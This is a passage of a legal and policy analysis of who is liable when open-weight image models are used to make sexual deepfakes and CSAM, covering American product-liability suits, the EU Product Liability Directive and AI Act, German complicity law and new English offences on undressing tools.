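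The plaintiffs have an unusually concrete example of a safer design in Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability released with downloadable weights eight months before SDXL. Plaintiffs in design cases often have to rely on an expert's sketch of what the manufacturer might have built. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports their allegation that Stability strengthened its safeguards in version 2.0, then rolled them back because "disgruntled" users found the restrictions prudish. Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs' law firm, describes this as choosing profits over safety.

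Stability can reply that a safer design must also be a reasonable one, and that many users abandoned version 2.0 because it was also worse at innocent tasks. It can also question whether better safeguards in SDXL would have protected these plaintiffs, since version 1.5 remained online. The comparison helps the plaintiffs most if the app that made the pictures ran on SDXL or a model derived from it.

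A broader objection to any suit over a deliberate fake is that the model worked properly. American courts have generally refused to call a gun defective merely because it fires when somebody pulls the trigger, and an image model that produces a convincing nude is also functioning well. But a product can also be defective because it lacks a safety device, as a saw may be without a blade guard. The neighbour would have to persuade a court that suppressing a model's ability to make fake nudes of people is more like adding a guard than blunting the saw.

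In *Deepfake Liability*, Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) argue that courts should hold companies that develop AI models liable for a design defect unless they add safeguards against the "easy, anonymous, and untraceable" creation of sexual fakes of identifiable people. Victims could claim compensation or the company's profits. The three consider it hopeless to pursue the usual defendants, because users are hard to identify and seldom have money, and Section 230 protects the social networks where fakes circulate. They argue that the developers profit from the models, know about the harm and are best placed to reduce it.

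The proposal works best for hosted models, because a downloaded model has no user accounts that could be used to trace who made a picture. A company that gives its weights away may also have few profits from them to hand over. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan lists open-source release and the transmission of model weights among the limits on the scope of products liability.

Congress could settle whether an AI model is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people bring federal product liability claims over them. Congress does not appear to have passed it. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that in autumn 2026 senators from both parties were still pressing for civil and criminal liability for the makers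 and users of advanced models. A federal definition would spare the neighbour the argument about mushrooms and charts, but she would still have to prove a defect and connect it to the picture.

### The European Directive

The European Union has already passed a law to replace one from 1985 that left it uncertain whether software was a product. The new law, *Liability for defective products* (2024), also known as Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, also titled *Liability for defective products*. Member states must write the Directive into their own law by then, and with few exceptions they may not make it stricter or more lenient.

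The old rules still apply to products already on the market, which should include Stable Diffusion and the other models developers have published so far. It is less clear which rules apply when somebody first downloads an old model in 2027. A product comes onto the market when someone first makes it available in the Union, and the Directive does not explain whether that means the first download of the file or every new copy. If a business substantially modifies an old model and markets its own version, that version will be a new product under the new rules.

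The Directive covers software whether people install it on a device or use it over the internet, so the American dispute about whether a hosted chatbot is a service does not arise. The preamble lists AI systems as an example of software and treats their providers as manufacturers. The Directive does not cover information, including media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software".

Weights do not appear in that list or anywhere else in the text. They are probably better read as software than as information, because the preamble explains the inclusion of software by the damage it can cause "through its execution", and running a model means executing calculations with its weights. They could also count as a component, a term that covers intangible items built into a product. A developer could argue, however, that a file of numbers is information.

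### Free software and commercial activity

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. In the preamble, the European Union's legislators explained that they did not want to hamper research and innovation, and that they considered software supplied in this way never to enter the market. Uploading it to an open repository does not change this unless the upload is part of a commercial activity. Non-profit organisations will normally fall outside the rules.

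Many open-weight models may not be free and open-source software in this sense. The preamble describes licences that let anyone run, study, change and redistribute a program whose source code is public. A licence that forbids certain uses does not let everyone run the model for any purpose. The ban on misuse that a developer relies on elsewhere could therefore weaken its claim to the exclusion. Losing the exclusion would probably make no practical difference to a hobbyist or a university, because the main rules cover only products supplied commercially.

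Most disputes will therefore be about what counts as commercial. The Directive covers software supplied in exchange for money, or for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. Software supplied at no charge can also be covered, because the Directive elsewhere includes commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge", such as products supplied in a sponsoring campaign.

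A business that builds free software into its own product is liable for defects in that software. The original author is not liable if they supplied it outside a commercial activity. This puts the responsibility on someone who earns money and can test the software before using it. The rule works well when the business is a bank or a carmaker, but it helps the neighbour less, because the business in her case is an undressing app whose owner may be anonymous.

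### Which kinds of harm count

Whether or not the model is a product, the neighbour can claim only for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data she does not use professionally. The fake does not damage her property, and her original photograph is intact.

Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the preamble, a doctor must have certified the damage, and it must affect the victim's general state of health and be of a kind that could require treatment. Privacy infringements do not trigger liability by themselves, so she cannot claim only for the humiliation of knowing that colleagues have seen the picture, or for the loss of control over her own image. If she develops depression or an anxiety disorder that a doctor diagnoses, she can claim for it, and also for the resulting suffering as far as her country's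 law compensates it.

Some victims will meet this condition. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues cite reports of lasting anxiety and suicidal tendencies among adolescents depicted in such fakes. But the rule excludes people who are badly wronged without becoming ill, and it makes victims disclose their medical history in a lawsuit about somebody else's behaviour.

She keeps her rights under other laws. European data protection law, for instance, can provide compensation for distress, and national law may protect her privacy or her image. The Directive's rules that make proof easier do not apply to those claims. In February 2025 the European Commission announced it would withdraw a companion proposal that would have made fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove.

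### Proving a defect, and the user's share

Under European Union law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, including some kinds of misuse. The law's examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and a child who behaves as children normally do. These differ from a customer who deliberately uses a model to humiliate his neighbour. The preamble's explanation of when a court may presume a defect refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and the customer's behaviour, though predictable, is unlawful in many countries.

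If the neighbour establishes a defect, the company cannot reduce its liability to her by blaming the customer. The Directive rules this out where a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, and its preamble gives the example of a person, quite possibly a criminal, who exploits a security flaw. This is the clearest legislative answer to the claim that only the user is responsible, but it applies only if the product is defective, and the company will argue that a model which obeys its user is not.

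A manufacturer also cannot use contract terms to exclude its liability to a person injured by a defective product, and listing a product's dangers does not make it safe. A model card that warns of harmful content would therefore offer little defence, although a court may consider how the company presented the model when deciding what safety people could expect.

The neighbour normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its records of training data and tests. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A developer's duties under other laws can therefore matter, including those under the AI Act, which has its own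 exemption for open models.

Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link. The claimant then need only show that the defect or link is likely, and she does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. They would help her most in proving the causal link between the training data and the picture, and less in establishing what safety the public may expect from an image model, which is more a value judgment than a technical question.

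### The download, the hosted version and the app

Suppose the company publishes its model in 2027 and the neighbour has a diagnosed anxiety disorder. If her claim concerns the free download, she must first show that the company acted commercially. The company will say that it didn't ask for money or data. She can answer that the free version advertises the paid one, like a free sample. Her argument is good if the two are the same model under the same name, and weaker if the company publishes research versions that have little to do with its business.

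The stranger's fine-tuning is a harder problem for the neighbour. A manufacturer escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. If the company had removed sexual images from its training data and the stranger added them, this defence looks strong. If the model could already produce nudes and the stranger only made it better at matching a face, the neighbour can argue that the defect existed at release. As a component supplier, the company also has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product, and it will argue that the app's design is at fault.

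The defence about later defects fails if they result from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, and the European Union's definition of control includes modifications by others that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". The neighbour could therefore argue that the company authorised the modification, because an open licence expressly permits modification. This argument is ingenious, but no court has tested it. The company would answer that it permitted changes in general but banned this one, and that legislators were thinking of authorised repairers and suppliers of updates, not the general public. The company probably has the better argument, and the ban in its licence would help it more here than in most other disputes.

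Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market becomes its manufacturer. A hobbyist who gives away an adapter for a model is likely to escape a manufacturer's liability because he has not put anything on the market. If he sells early access to his adapters through a subscription, he may have done so.

The neighbour would have a much stronger claim if the fake had been made with the company's paid hosted version. The company supplies that version commercially and keeps control of it after release, so it cannot easily argue that the version should be judged only as it was when it first went online. The company may also have records of what the customer asked for. Some hosted models already refuse such requests, which is evidence of the safety people can expect, though the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

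The app is plainly a commercial product, and the app-maker is liable for the model inside it as well as for its own work. An undressing app can be defective even when it does what its advertisements promise, because the standard is what the public at large may expect, and the public includes the people in the photographs. Finding the app-maker may be harder than proving the defect. If the app-maker is outside the Union, the neighbour can claim against its importer or authorised representative in the Union, if it has one. An app store can be liable if it fails to identify a responsible business within a month of her request, but only if it presents the app in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the store, or a trader under its control, supplied it.

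If both the company and the app-maker are liable, she can claim the full amount from either. That gives her a reason to pursue the company even when the app-maker is more to blame, so the company has reason to care who builds on its model.

### Should open models have an exemption?

In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) argues that open generative models should meet the same legal and ethical standards as closed ones. He used to be a lawyer at Ai2, a non-profit that publishes open models. He accepts that openness helps researchers reproduce findings and understand how models work, but says this does not excuse copyright infringement, privacy violations or broken contracts. He finds little evidence that open models benefit society more than closed ones, and complains that their supporters dismiss malicious misuse as a necessary downside of progress. He would exempt only genuine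 non-commercial research, under strict conditions.

His argument is most convincing about large companies. He calls Meta, Alibaba and Stability AI "mostly closed" developers because they publish weights but hold back much of what went into them. It would be strange if such a company could avoid liability for a commercial product by making one part of it free. He makes a less complete case for strict liability, because he is mainly concerned with laws that developers may have broken themselves. Someone could believe that nobody should get away with breaking the law and still doubt that a publisher should pay for harm it caused without fault.

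The economic case for an exemption is that a university that publishes a model would have to pay for the harm it causes, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A company that sells a product can raise the price to cover the injuries it causes. The university earns nothing from downloads, cannot recall the file when something goes wrong, and under the European rules would generally remain exposed to liability for ten years. It would be rational for the university to stop publishing even if the model did more good than harm. This is a stronger version of Jeremy Howard's warning that liability would leave general-purpose tools to big businesses.

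By the same reasoning, however, a developer that pays for none of the harm will publish some models that do more harm than good, or skip an inexpensive test. Commercial developers also benefit from free publication, for example by gaining customers for their hosted services. Nobody has shown that liability would end free publication, because no country has yet applied strict product liability to published weights for long enough to find out. That prediction is most plausible for universities and volunteers, and the Directive and Atkinson both make some allowance for them.

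The Directive and Atkinson's proposal differ over hobbyists. The Directive's exclusion applies to any non-commercial supply, without further conditions, so it covers a hobbyist who gives away an undressing model as well as a professor who publishes one for study. Under Atkinson's proposal, the hobbyist would have no protection because he was not doing research. The professor would be protected if she met certain conditions, which legislators could use to require a check of the training data and a test of how easily others can use the model for undressing.

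## Can publishing a model be a crime?

A hobbyist who gives away an undressing model probably owes the neighbour nothing under the European product liability rules. In England, however, he may have been committing a crime since June 2026, when a new offence of supplying such tools took effect. In countries without such an offence, prosecutors have to argue that the developer was complicit in a user's crime.

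### Complicity in German law

In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues examined how German law would treat a developer whose image model someone used to make CSAM. They knew of no pending criminal proceedings against any generative AI provider, so they interpreted existing statutes rather than analysing cases.

Two computer scientists wrote a template scenario involving a user, a model and the person legally responsible for the model. It runs from development through publication and download to the user's request and the finished picture. They then varied eleven properties of the model and its release, such as whether people could download it and whether its terms of use banned CSAM. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's central office for cybercrime and two legal scholars assessed the scenarios separately, then settled their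 differences in joint meetings. The paper presents only the agreed results, so readers can't tell which points were contested, but it does show how prosecutors who might bring such a charge would think about it.

In the baseline case, a developer publishes a general-purpose model that makes realistic images, after using up-to-date methods to keep it from producing CSAM. The terms of use don't mention CSAM. A user in Germany downloads the model, runs it at home and makes an illegal picture. The user is the main offender, but the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting because he gave the user access to it.

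Both must have acted with intent, since German law does not punish negligence in this area. Conditional intent is enough, meaning that the person recognises that a crime may result from his actions, accepts that, and goes ahead. Someone who sees the same risk but seriously trusts that nothing will happen is only negligent. Few developers could now claim they had never considered that an image model might be misused, so a trial would probably depend on whether the developer had accepted the risk or had reason to trust the safeguards.

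### What raises or lowers the risk

According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, aiding and abetting is unlikely if state-of-the-art safeguards reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates. Missing or outdated safeguards may indicate that the developer consciously accepted the risk. The relevant standard is the state of the art when the user gets access to the model, which for a downloadable model is the moment of download. An unchanged model that met the standard at publication could therefore fall short two years later. For this reason, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn researchers that permanent archives may not let them replace or withdraw a file.

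The developer's stated purpose usually makes no difference, but listing nudity among the intended uses can help prove intent. The intention to help is obvious when a developer makes an adapter specifically to produce CSAM. Technical expertise also counts against a developer, since an expert can less plausibly claim to have trusted that nobody would misuse the model. The risk assessments that the European Union's AI Act requires from some companies might also serve as evidence, because a proper assessment should have identified the danger.

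If a third party modifies the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last. A case against the original developer is still possible, but harder to prove because the developer is further removed from the user. Restricting a model to drawings and cartoons doesn't remove the risk either. In Germany, making such a picture for oneself is not an offence, but making one to distribute it can be, and the developer cannot know what the user intends.

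Hosting a model gives the developer more control and more knowledge. A company that stores users' pictures isn't automatically liable for illegal ones, but it must remove them without delay once it knows about them. If it knowingly sells a collection of prompts and pictures that includes CSAM, it may itself be a main offender in distributing it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues still recommend hosting over publishing, because a host can update its safeguards or shut the service down.

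On one surprisingly harsh view, an acceptable use policy that bans CSAM does not protect the developer, and a prosecutor could use the ban to prove that the developer foresaw the risk and accepted it. The ban seems poor evidence of acceptance, though, unless the developer never tried to back it up with safeguards.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice has also been more lenient towards people whose ordinary business happens to help a criminal. A supplier who merely thinks a customer might commit a crime is usually not an accomplice, unless he recognises a risk so high that he is in effect choosing to support someone evidently inclined to commit one. The developer of a general model knows nothing about most of the people who download it, so this case law should protect a developer who took ordinary precautions. It offers less protection to someone who publishes an adapter for generating nudes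 on a forum where users discuss children.

### Why prosecutors would charge a person

German criminal law applies only to human beings, because it holds that guilt requires a conscious decision to break the law. The authorities can fine a company, but a criminal court cannot convict it. If a company published the model, the defendant would be its legal representative, not the programmers it employs. A researcher or independent developer who publishes a model would be personally liable. Moving abroad might not prevent prosecution, because German prosecutors can pursue CSAM offences committed anywhere, even when no German is involved.

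Prosecutors have charged an executive over customers' actions before. In 1998, a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because users could reach CSAM through the company's internet service. A higher court overturned the verdict in 1999, but according to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, new laws didn't give providers legal certainty until 2007. The case shows that prosecutors can bring charges before the law is settled. It also suggests that a conviction might be overturned, although CompuServe only provided access to other people's pictures, whereas an image model makes new ones.

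Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that other experts might disagree, and that a conviction would require a prosecutor and judges who accept their reading. They also worry that existing law may unintentionally criminalise researchers who share weights, and suggest that legislators clarify which uses need less moderation. Their study does not cover the neighbour's case, because she is an adult. Nobody can be an accomplice unless there is a crime to assist, and many countries have only recently begun to criminalise making sexual fakes of adults. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, found that a range of countries punish distributing such fakes, while fewer punish creating or requesting them. South Korea, among the strictest, punishes creating one with up to seven years in prison and watching one with up to three.

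### Models made for child abuse

In the United Kingdom, AI-generated CSAM was already illegal to make, possess or distribute, but a model fine-tuned to produce it was not. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet describes offenders who train ordinary models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

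Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" sexual abuse images of children, or for facilitating their creation. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", so a file of weights or an adapter is covered whether or not it counts as a product. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is guilty as well.

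The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026, according to the published text of Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Part 5 also contains an offence of facilitating child sexual abuse by running or moderating an internet service, which was not in force either. That offence carries up to ten years in prison, but the prosecution must prove that the person intended to facilitate abuse.

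The factsheet states that the offence over models "will not criminalise AI developers" and that its targets are people who optimise models specifically for abuse. A factsheet doesn't bind a court, but the wording of the offence supports it. A developer who builds a model for pictures in general has not made it "for use for" creating CSAM, even if it can do so. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, the government amended the wording in March to clarify it. Under the amended version, a supplier is guilty only if the thing supplied was itself made or adapted for abuse. A general model does not meet that test just because the supplier knows some users will abuse it.

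Someone who possesses or supplies a model made for abuse has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew what it was nor had cause to suspect it. A site such as Hugging Face commits no offence by unknowingly storing a user's file, provided it removes the file promptly once it knows what it is. The platform therefore has good reason to read the complaints it receives, but little reason to look for such models itself.

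### The problem of testing

Criminal law has also made it harder for careful developers to test their models. If a developer tests its model by asking for CSAM and the model produces it, the developer has created an illegal image. In a memorandum published by Parliament, the UK government complained that developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail" and called continuous testing critical. Developers therefore had some excuse for not running the most direct test, but that excuse doesn't cover failing to check their training data against databases of known abuse images.

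The act lets ministers create a defence for people they authorise to test technology. These testers could investigate whether somebody had made or adapted a model to produce illegal material, and whether a model could be used to produce it. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw the authorisation. The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but testers have no defence under it until ministers make the regulations and authorise them.

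The defence could apply to the offence over models made for child abuse and to the offence of creating an intimate fake of an adult. The list of offences it could cover does not include the ban on undressing tools, although ministers can add to the list. This gap could matter to a developer who wants to fine-tune its own model to undress people in images, to test how easily a stranger could do the same. The developer could argue that it made the test version for research and never supplied it to anyone. Its position would be stronger if it kept the file secure and used no photographs of people without their consent.

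### The English ban on undressing tools

The ban on undressing tools came into force on 29 June 2026 and applies in England and Wales. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to create or modify a tool, or to provide or offer one to others, "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", meaning realistic fakes. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, and directors are liable on the same terms as for the offence over child abuse models. Possession alone is not an offence.

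A tool counts as being for a banned use if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think so. The prosecution does not have to prove what the toolmaker privately intended. Calling an app a fashion editor does not help its maker if its advertisements show women before and after undressing. The ministers responsible, Hanson and Levitt (2026), wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the ban covers apps, websites, AI models and bots, whether or not people use them for consensual images. They wanted to target the people and companies that design and supply the tools and profit from them.

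The statute gives toolmakers a defence if they can prove that they "took all reasonable steps to prevent the thing being used" to make fakes of people who have not consented. An app that lets adults make nudes of themselves could therefore be lawful if it reliably checked who was in the photograph, but a warning on the upload page would hardly be enough.

How the ban applies to a general model is less clear. Almost any good image model can help to create an intimate fake, and so can Photoshop, but a reasonable person would not say that Photoshop's maker supplies it for that purpose. The neutral-tool argument therefore still works under this statute, though a court would judge it from an outsider's point of view. The court could consider how the developer advertised the model, what it chose to train it on and what most people were using it for. A developer that promoted a general model as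 ideal for undressing people could be guilty even if it had built the model for other purposes, because the offence also covers supplying a thing for that use. By contrast, under the offence covering child abuse models, a supplier is guilty only if somebody made or adapted the thing for abuse.

If a court decided that a published model fell under the ban, its developer would have to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps. It could point to filtered training data, tests before release and quick responses to reports of abuse. A prosecutor might reply that the developer could have kept the weights private and offered only hosted access. The statute doesn't specify whether declining to publish counts as a reasonable step, which would be the most important question for developers of open models. The Home Office's guidance for the police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*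 (2026), issued on 15 October, is non-statutory and could not settle the point for a court.

### The European Union's ban

The European Union has dealt with undressing tools through its AI Act, a product law enforced mostly through fines. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add such tools to the act's prohibited practices and to give companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. The agreement bans placing an AI system on the market if its purpose is to create CSAM or intimate fakes of identifiable people without their consent, or if it lacks reasonable safety measures against creating them. It also bans using a system to create such material. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

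The European agreement's provision on safety measures goes further than the English offence. An English court first asks whether a reasonable person would regard the tool as meant for intimate fakes, and only then considers the precautions. Under the agreement, a general image system can break the rules solely because its provider took no reasonable precautions. The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, so publishing the code would not be a defence.

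For its downloadable weights, the company in the example could also argue that it published a model and that the app-maker built the AI system. The AI Act distinguishes the two, and a model usually becomes a system only when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. The argument is weaker if the company also published a program for running the weights and typing in prompts, as developers of image models often do. It fails for the company's hosted service, which is plainly a system.

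### The Take It Down Act

American federal law focuses on what happens to a picture after it is made. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person online without their consent. It covers genuine pictures and what the act calls digital forgeries. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' material have also had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

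The act does not criminalise making or supplying a tool, nor does it cover a fake of an adult that its maker keeps private. If the customer in the example posts the picture, he commits a crime, and a social network that ignores the neighbour's request breaks the rules. The app-maker, the stranger and the company would not be liable under the act unless they published such pictures themselves, perhaps as samples.

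The Constitution is a reason for caution about banning tools, because American courts protect much software and imagery as speech, and a ban would also affect lawful uses. Targeting the publication of fakes also makes sense because a fake usually does most of its damage when other people see it. But this approach leaves the victim to find and report each copy while the app keeps producing more. Without an offence aimed at tools, federal prosecutors would have to prove complicity in somebody's publication to charge a toolmaker, or rely on other laws, such as those on child sexual abuse material.

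### Actions against the makers of undressing tools

American authorities and victims have instead used civil law against toolmakers. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of sixteen undressing websites under California's unfair competition law. His office said people had visited the sites more than 200 million times in six months. One operator, Briver, settled in 2025, agreeing to pay a penalty and stop running such sites. Chiu did not sue the developers of the models these businesses used to make the pictures they sold.

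In June 2025, Meta sued a Hong Kong company, Joy Timeline, to stop it from advertising its CrushAI undressing apps on Facebook and Instagram. That October, a teenager in New Jersey sued the company behind ClothOff, an app that a classmate had used to make a nude image of her from a photograph taken when she was 14. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands. Making such a company appear in court or pay is much harder than suing it.

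All three suits concern specialised tools whose advertising made their purpose obvious. The Tennessee teenagers, who first sued xAI and later added Stability AI as a defendant, are suing the developers of general models, but theirs is also a civil case. A prosecutor who charged such a developer with a crime would need to prove more, and would have to explain why the developer deserved punishment when an app-maker with a clearer purpose was still in business.

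### The customer, the app-maker, the stranger and the company

If the customer lives in England, he has committed a crime even if he never shows anyone the picture. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought two offences into force on 6 February 2026: creating an intimate fake of an adult and requesting one. Neither applies if the person depicted consented or the user reasonably believed they had. Bailie notes that only magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious crimes, can try these offences. The person who supplied the tool could face up to three years in prison, so English law allows a heavier sentence for the supplier than for the user who chose the victim. The heavier sentence makes sense if one tool produces thousands of fakes, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the user is responsible.

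The app-maker is the clearest target of the English ban. He sells a tool for undressing people in photographs, and his only realistic defence would be that he had taken all reasonable steps to make sure the people pictured agreed. The European ban also covers him if he offers the app there. The main obstacle is finding him. The English offence covers acts abroad by British nationals and companies, but that won't help much if he is a foreigner operating from a country that does not cooperate.

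The stranger risks prosecution in England for adapting the model, and for supplying it if he uploads the result. Unlike the product liability rules, the offence has no exception for people who work for free. If his version removes the clothes from any photograph, a reasonable person would have little doubt about its purpose. If he had trained it to produce CSAM, the separate offence would apply once ministers bring it into force, and people who only kept a copy could also be guilty.

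The company has the best defence. It made a general model, and neither English offence applies merely because a stranger could turn the model into something else. In Germany, if somebody used the stranger's version to make CSAM, prosecutors would look first at the stranger, then at whether the company's safeguards were up to date when he downloaded the model. The company's executives would be at greater risk if it had tested the model, learned that it undressed people on request, and published it unchanged, because the test would be evidence of what they knew. Skipping the test would still be a mistake under the English and European bans, because the company may have to show that its precautions were reasonable.

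The company faces more legal risk from its hosted service than from its free download, because on the service it can refuse a customer's request to undress a woman. If the service routinely carries out such requests and the company knows this, a reasonable person might regard the service as a tool for intimate fakes. The company could still point to the service's many other uses, but it would struggle to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps if it had not even filtered the prompts.

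## What duties do regulators place on developers of open models?

The criminal offences in England and Germany mostly do not apply to developers of general models. Regulators can still require these developers to take precautions before anyone commits a crime. A month after Stable Diffusion came out, Anna Eshoo, then a Democratic congresswoman from California, asked the White House to intervene.

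### American policy since Stable Diffusion

Eshoo wrote to the president's national security advisor and the head of the White House science office. In her letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, she called the release unsafe and said Stability AI "knew or should have known" people would misuse the model. Users had already posted generated pictures of violently beaten Asian women, and several threads on the forum 4chan were devoted to pornography made with the model, some of it showing real people. She added that nobody could know how many illegal images people were making on their own computers.

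Eshoo's most damaging evidence was a message that Emad Mostaque sent to users in the company's chat before the release. He told anyone who wanted pornographic or offensive pictures to "make it on your own GPUs when the model is released" and said which graphics cards would work. Eshoo read this as instructions for misuse. More charitably, he may have been keeping a shared test service clean, and most pornography is legal. Either way, he expected people to use the download for things he did not want on the company's computers.

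Eshoo suggested export controls, which the United States applies to technology with both civilian and military uses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) objected to restricting access and described Stable Diffusion as similar to closed competitors such as DALL-E 2. The pictures were similar, but Eshoo objected that people could use Stable Diffusion at home to carry out requests that DALL-E 2 blocked.

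Export controls were a poor remedy because they restrict what leaves the country, and would not have stopped an American from using a model to harm another American. In January 2025, the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most advanced models but exempted weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

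By then, the Commerce Department had studied open weights at President Biden's request. Its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, considered restricting the availability of weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* recommended the second option and advised against restrictions "at this time". The official summary, NTIA (2024), emphasised that open weights make AI tools available to small companies, researchers and non-profits. New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024) praised the agency for recognising that open models benefit competition, research and public safety.

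The recommendation applies only loosely to image models. The inquiry Biden ordered covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and the first Stable Diffusion had about one billion. Monitoring also works best against a danger that has not yet appeared, and by July 2024 people had been making intimate deepfakes with open models for nearly two years.

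President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged companies to publish open models. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. That would turn the claim that only the user is responsible into a limit on state law. Congress does not appear to have adopted the recommendation, and federal law does not appear to require developers to test a model or ask permission before publishing its weights.

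### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union regulates the developers of "general-purpose AI models" directly. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Offering a model for download in the Union counts as placing it on the market, even if the developer is based elsewhere.

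The first Stable Diffusion may have fallen below the threshold of 10^23 operations. Its developers reported 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia's A100 chips, which would reach the threshold only if the chips ran at about 60 percent of their top speed or more. The threshold is only indicative, however, and newer image and video models are often larger.

The table shows which duties apply to a model above the threshold. A model has "systemic risk" if it is about as capable as the most advanced models.

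| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the Union, if based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
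| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models support research and are transparent anyway. Anyone can examine published weights, so a separate file for the authorities adds less. But nobody can tell from the weights which pictures a model learned from, which is a good reason to keep the summary of training data compulsory. Even so, a summary reveals much less than LAION's public list of web addresses, which let David Thiel look for known abuse images one by one.

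To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model, and must not charge for it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that requiring commercial users to pay counts as charging, as does collecting personal data in return for access, except strictly for security. Stability AI's community licence, which is free only for users with less than a million dollars in annual revenue, seems to fail this test. A model under Apache 2.0 should pass. The company in the example probably passes too, if its free version is complete and usable without the paid service.

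While legislators were negotiating the act in 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and other supporters of open development asked them not to treat public collaboration on a model like the sale of a product. They feared that paperwork written for large companies would drive volunteers away. The exemption addresses much of this concern, since a volunteer project can usually manage a copyright policy and a data summary. Even the summary will be difficult for a developer who never recorded where the data came from, but this is a weaker objection because careful developers need those records anyway.

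### Why the exemption ends

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if it is just as capable. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of training.

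Open models are no longer exempt at this level because the additional duties address the danger a model poses, and a model isn't safer just because everyone can inspect it. But some of these duties are much harder to meet for a developer that publishes its model, since it learns of serious incidents only if somebody reports them.

Meta raised a broader objection in July 2025, when it refused to sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice for complying with the act. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond what the act required. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Mistral, which also publishes weights, signed the code, as did OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still obey the act and show by other means that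 it does.

These rules give the neighbour very little protection. Open image models fall far below the threshold for systemic risk, so this part of the act does not require their developers to evaluate or reduce the danger of intimate fakes. The developers must still take account of the act's new ban on undressing systems, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

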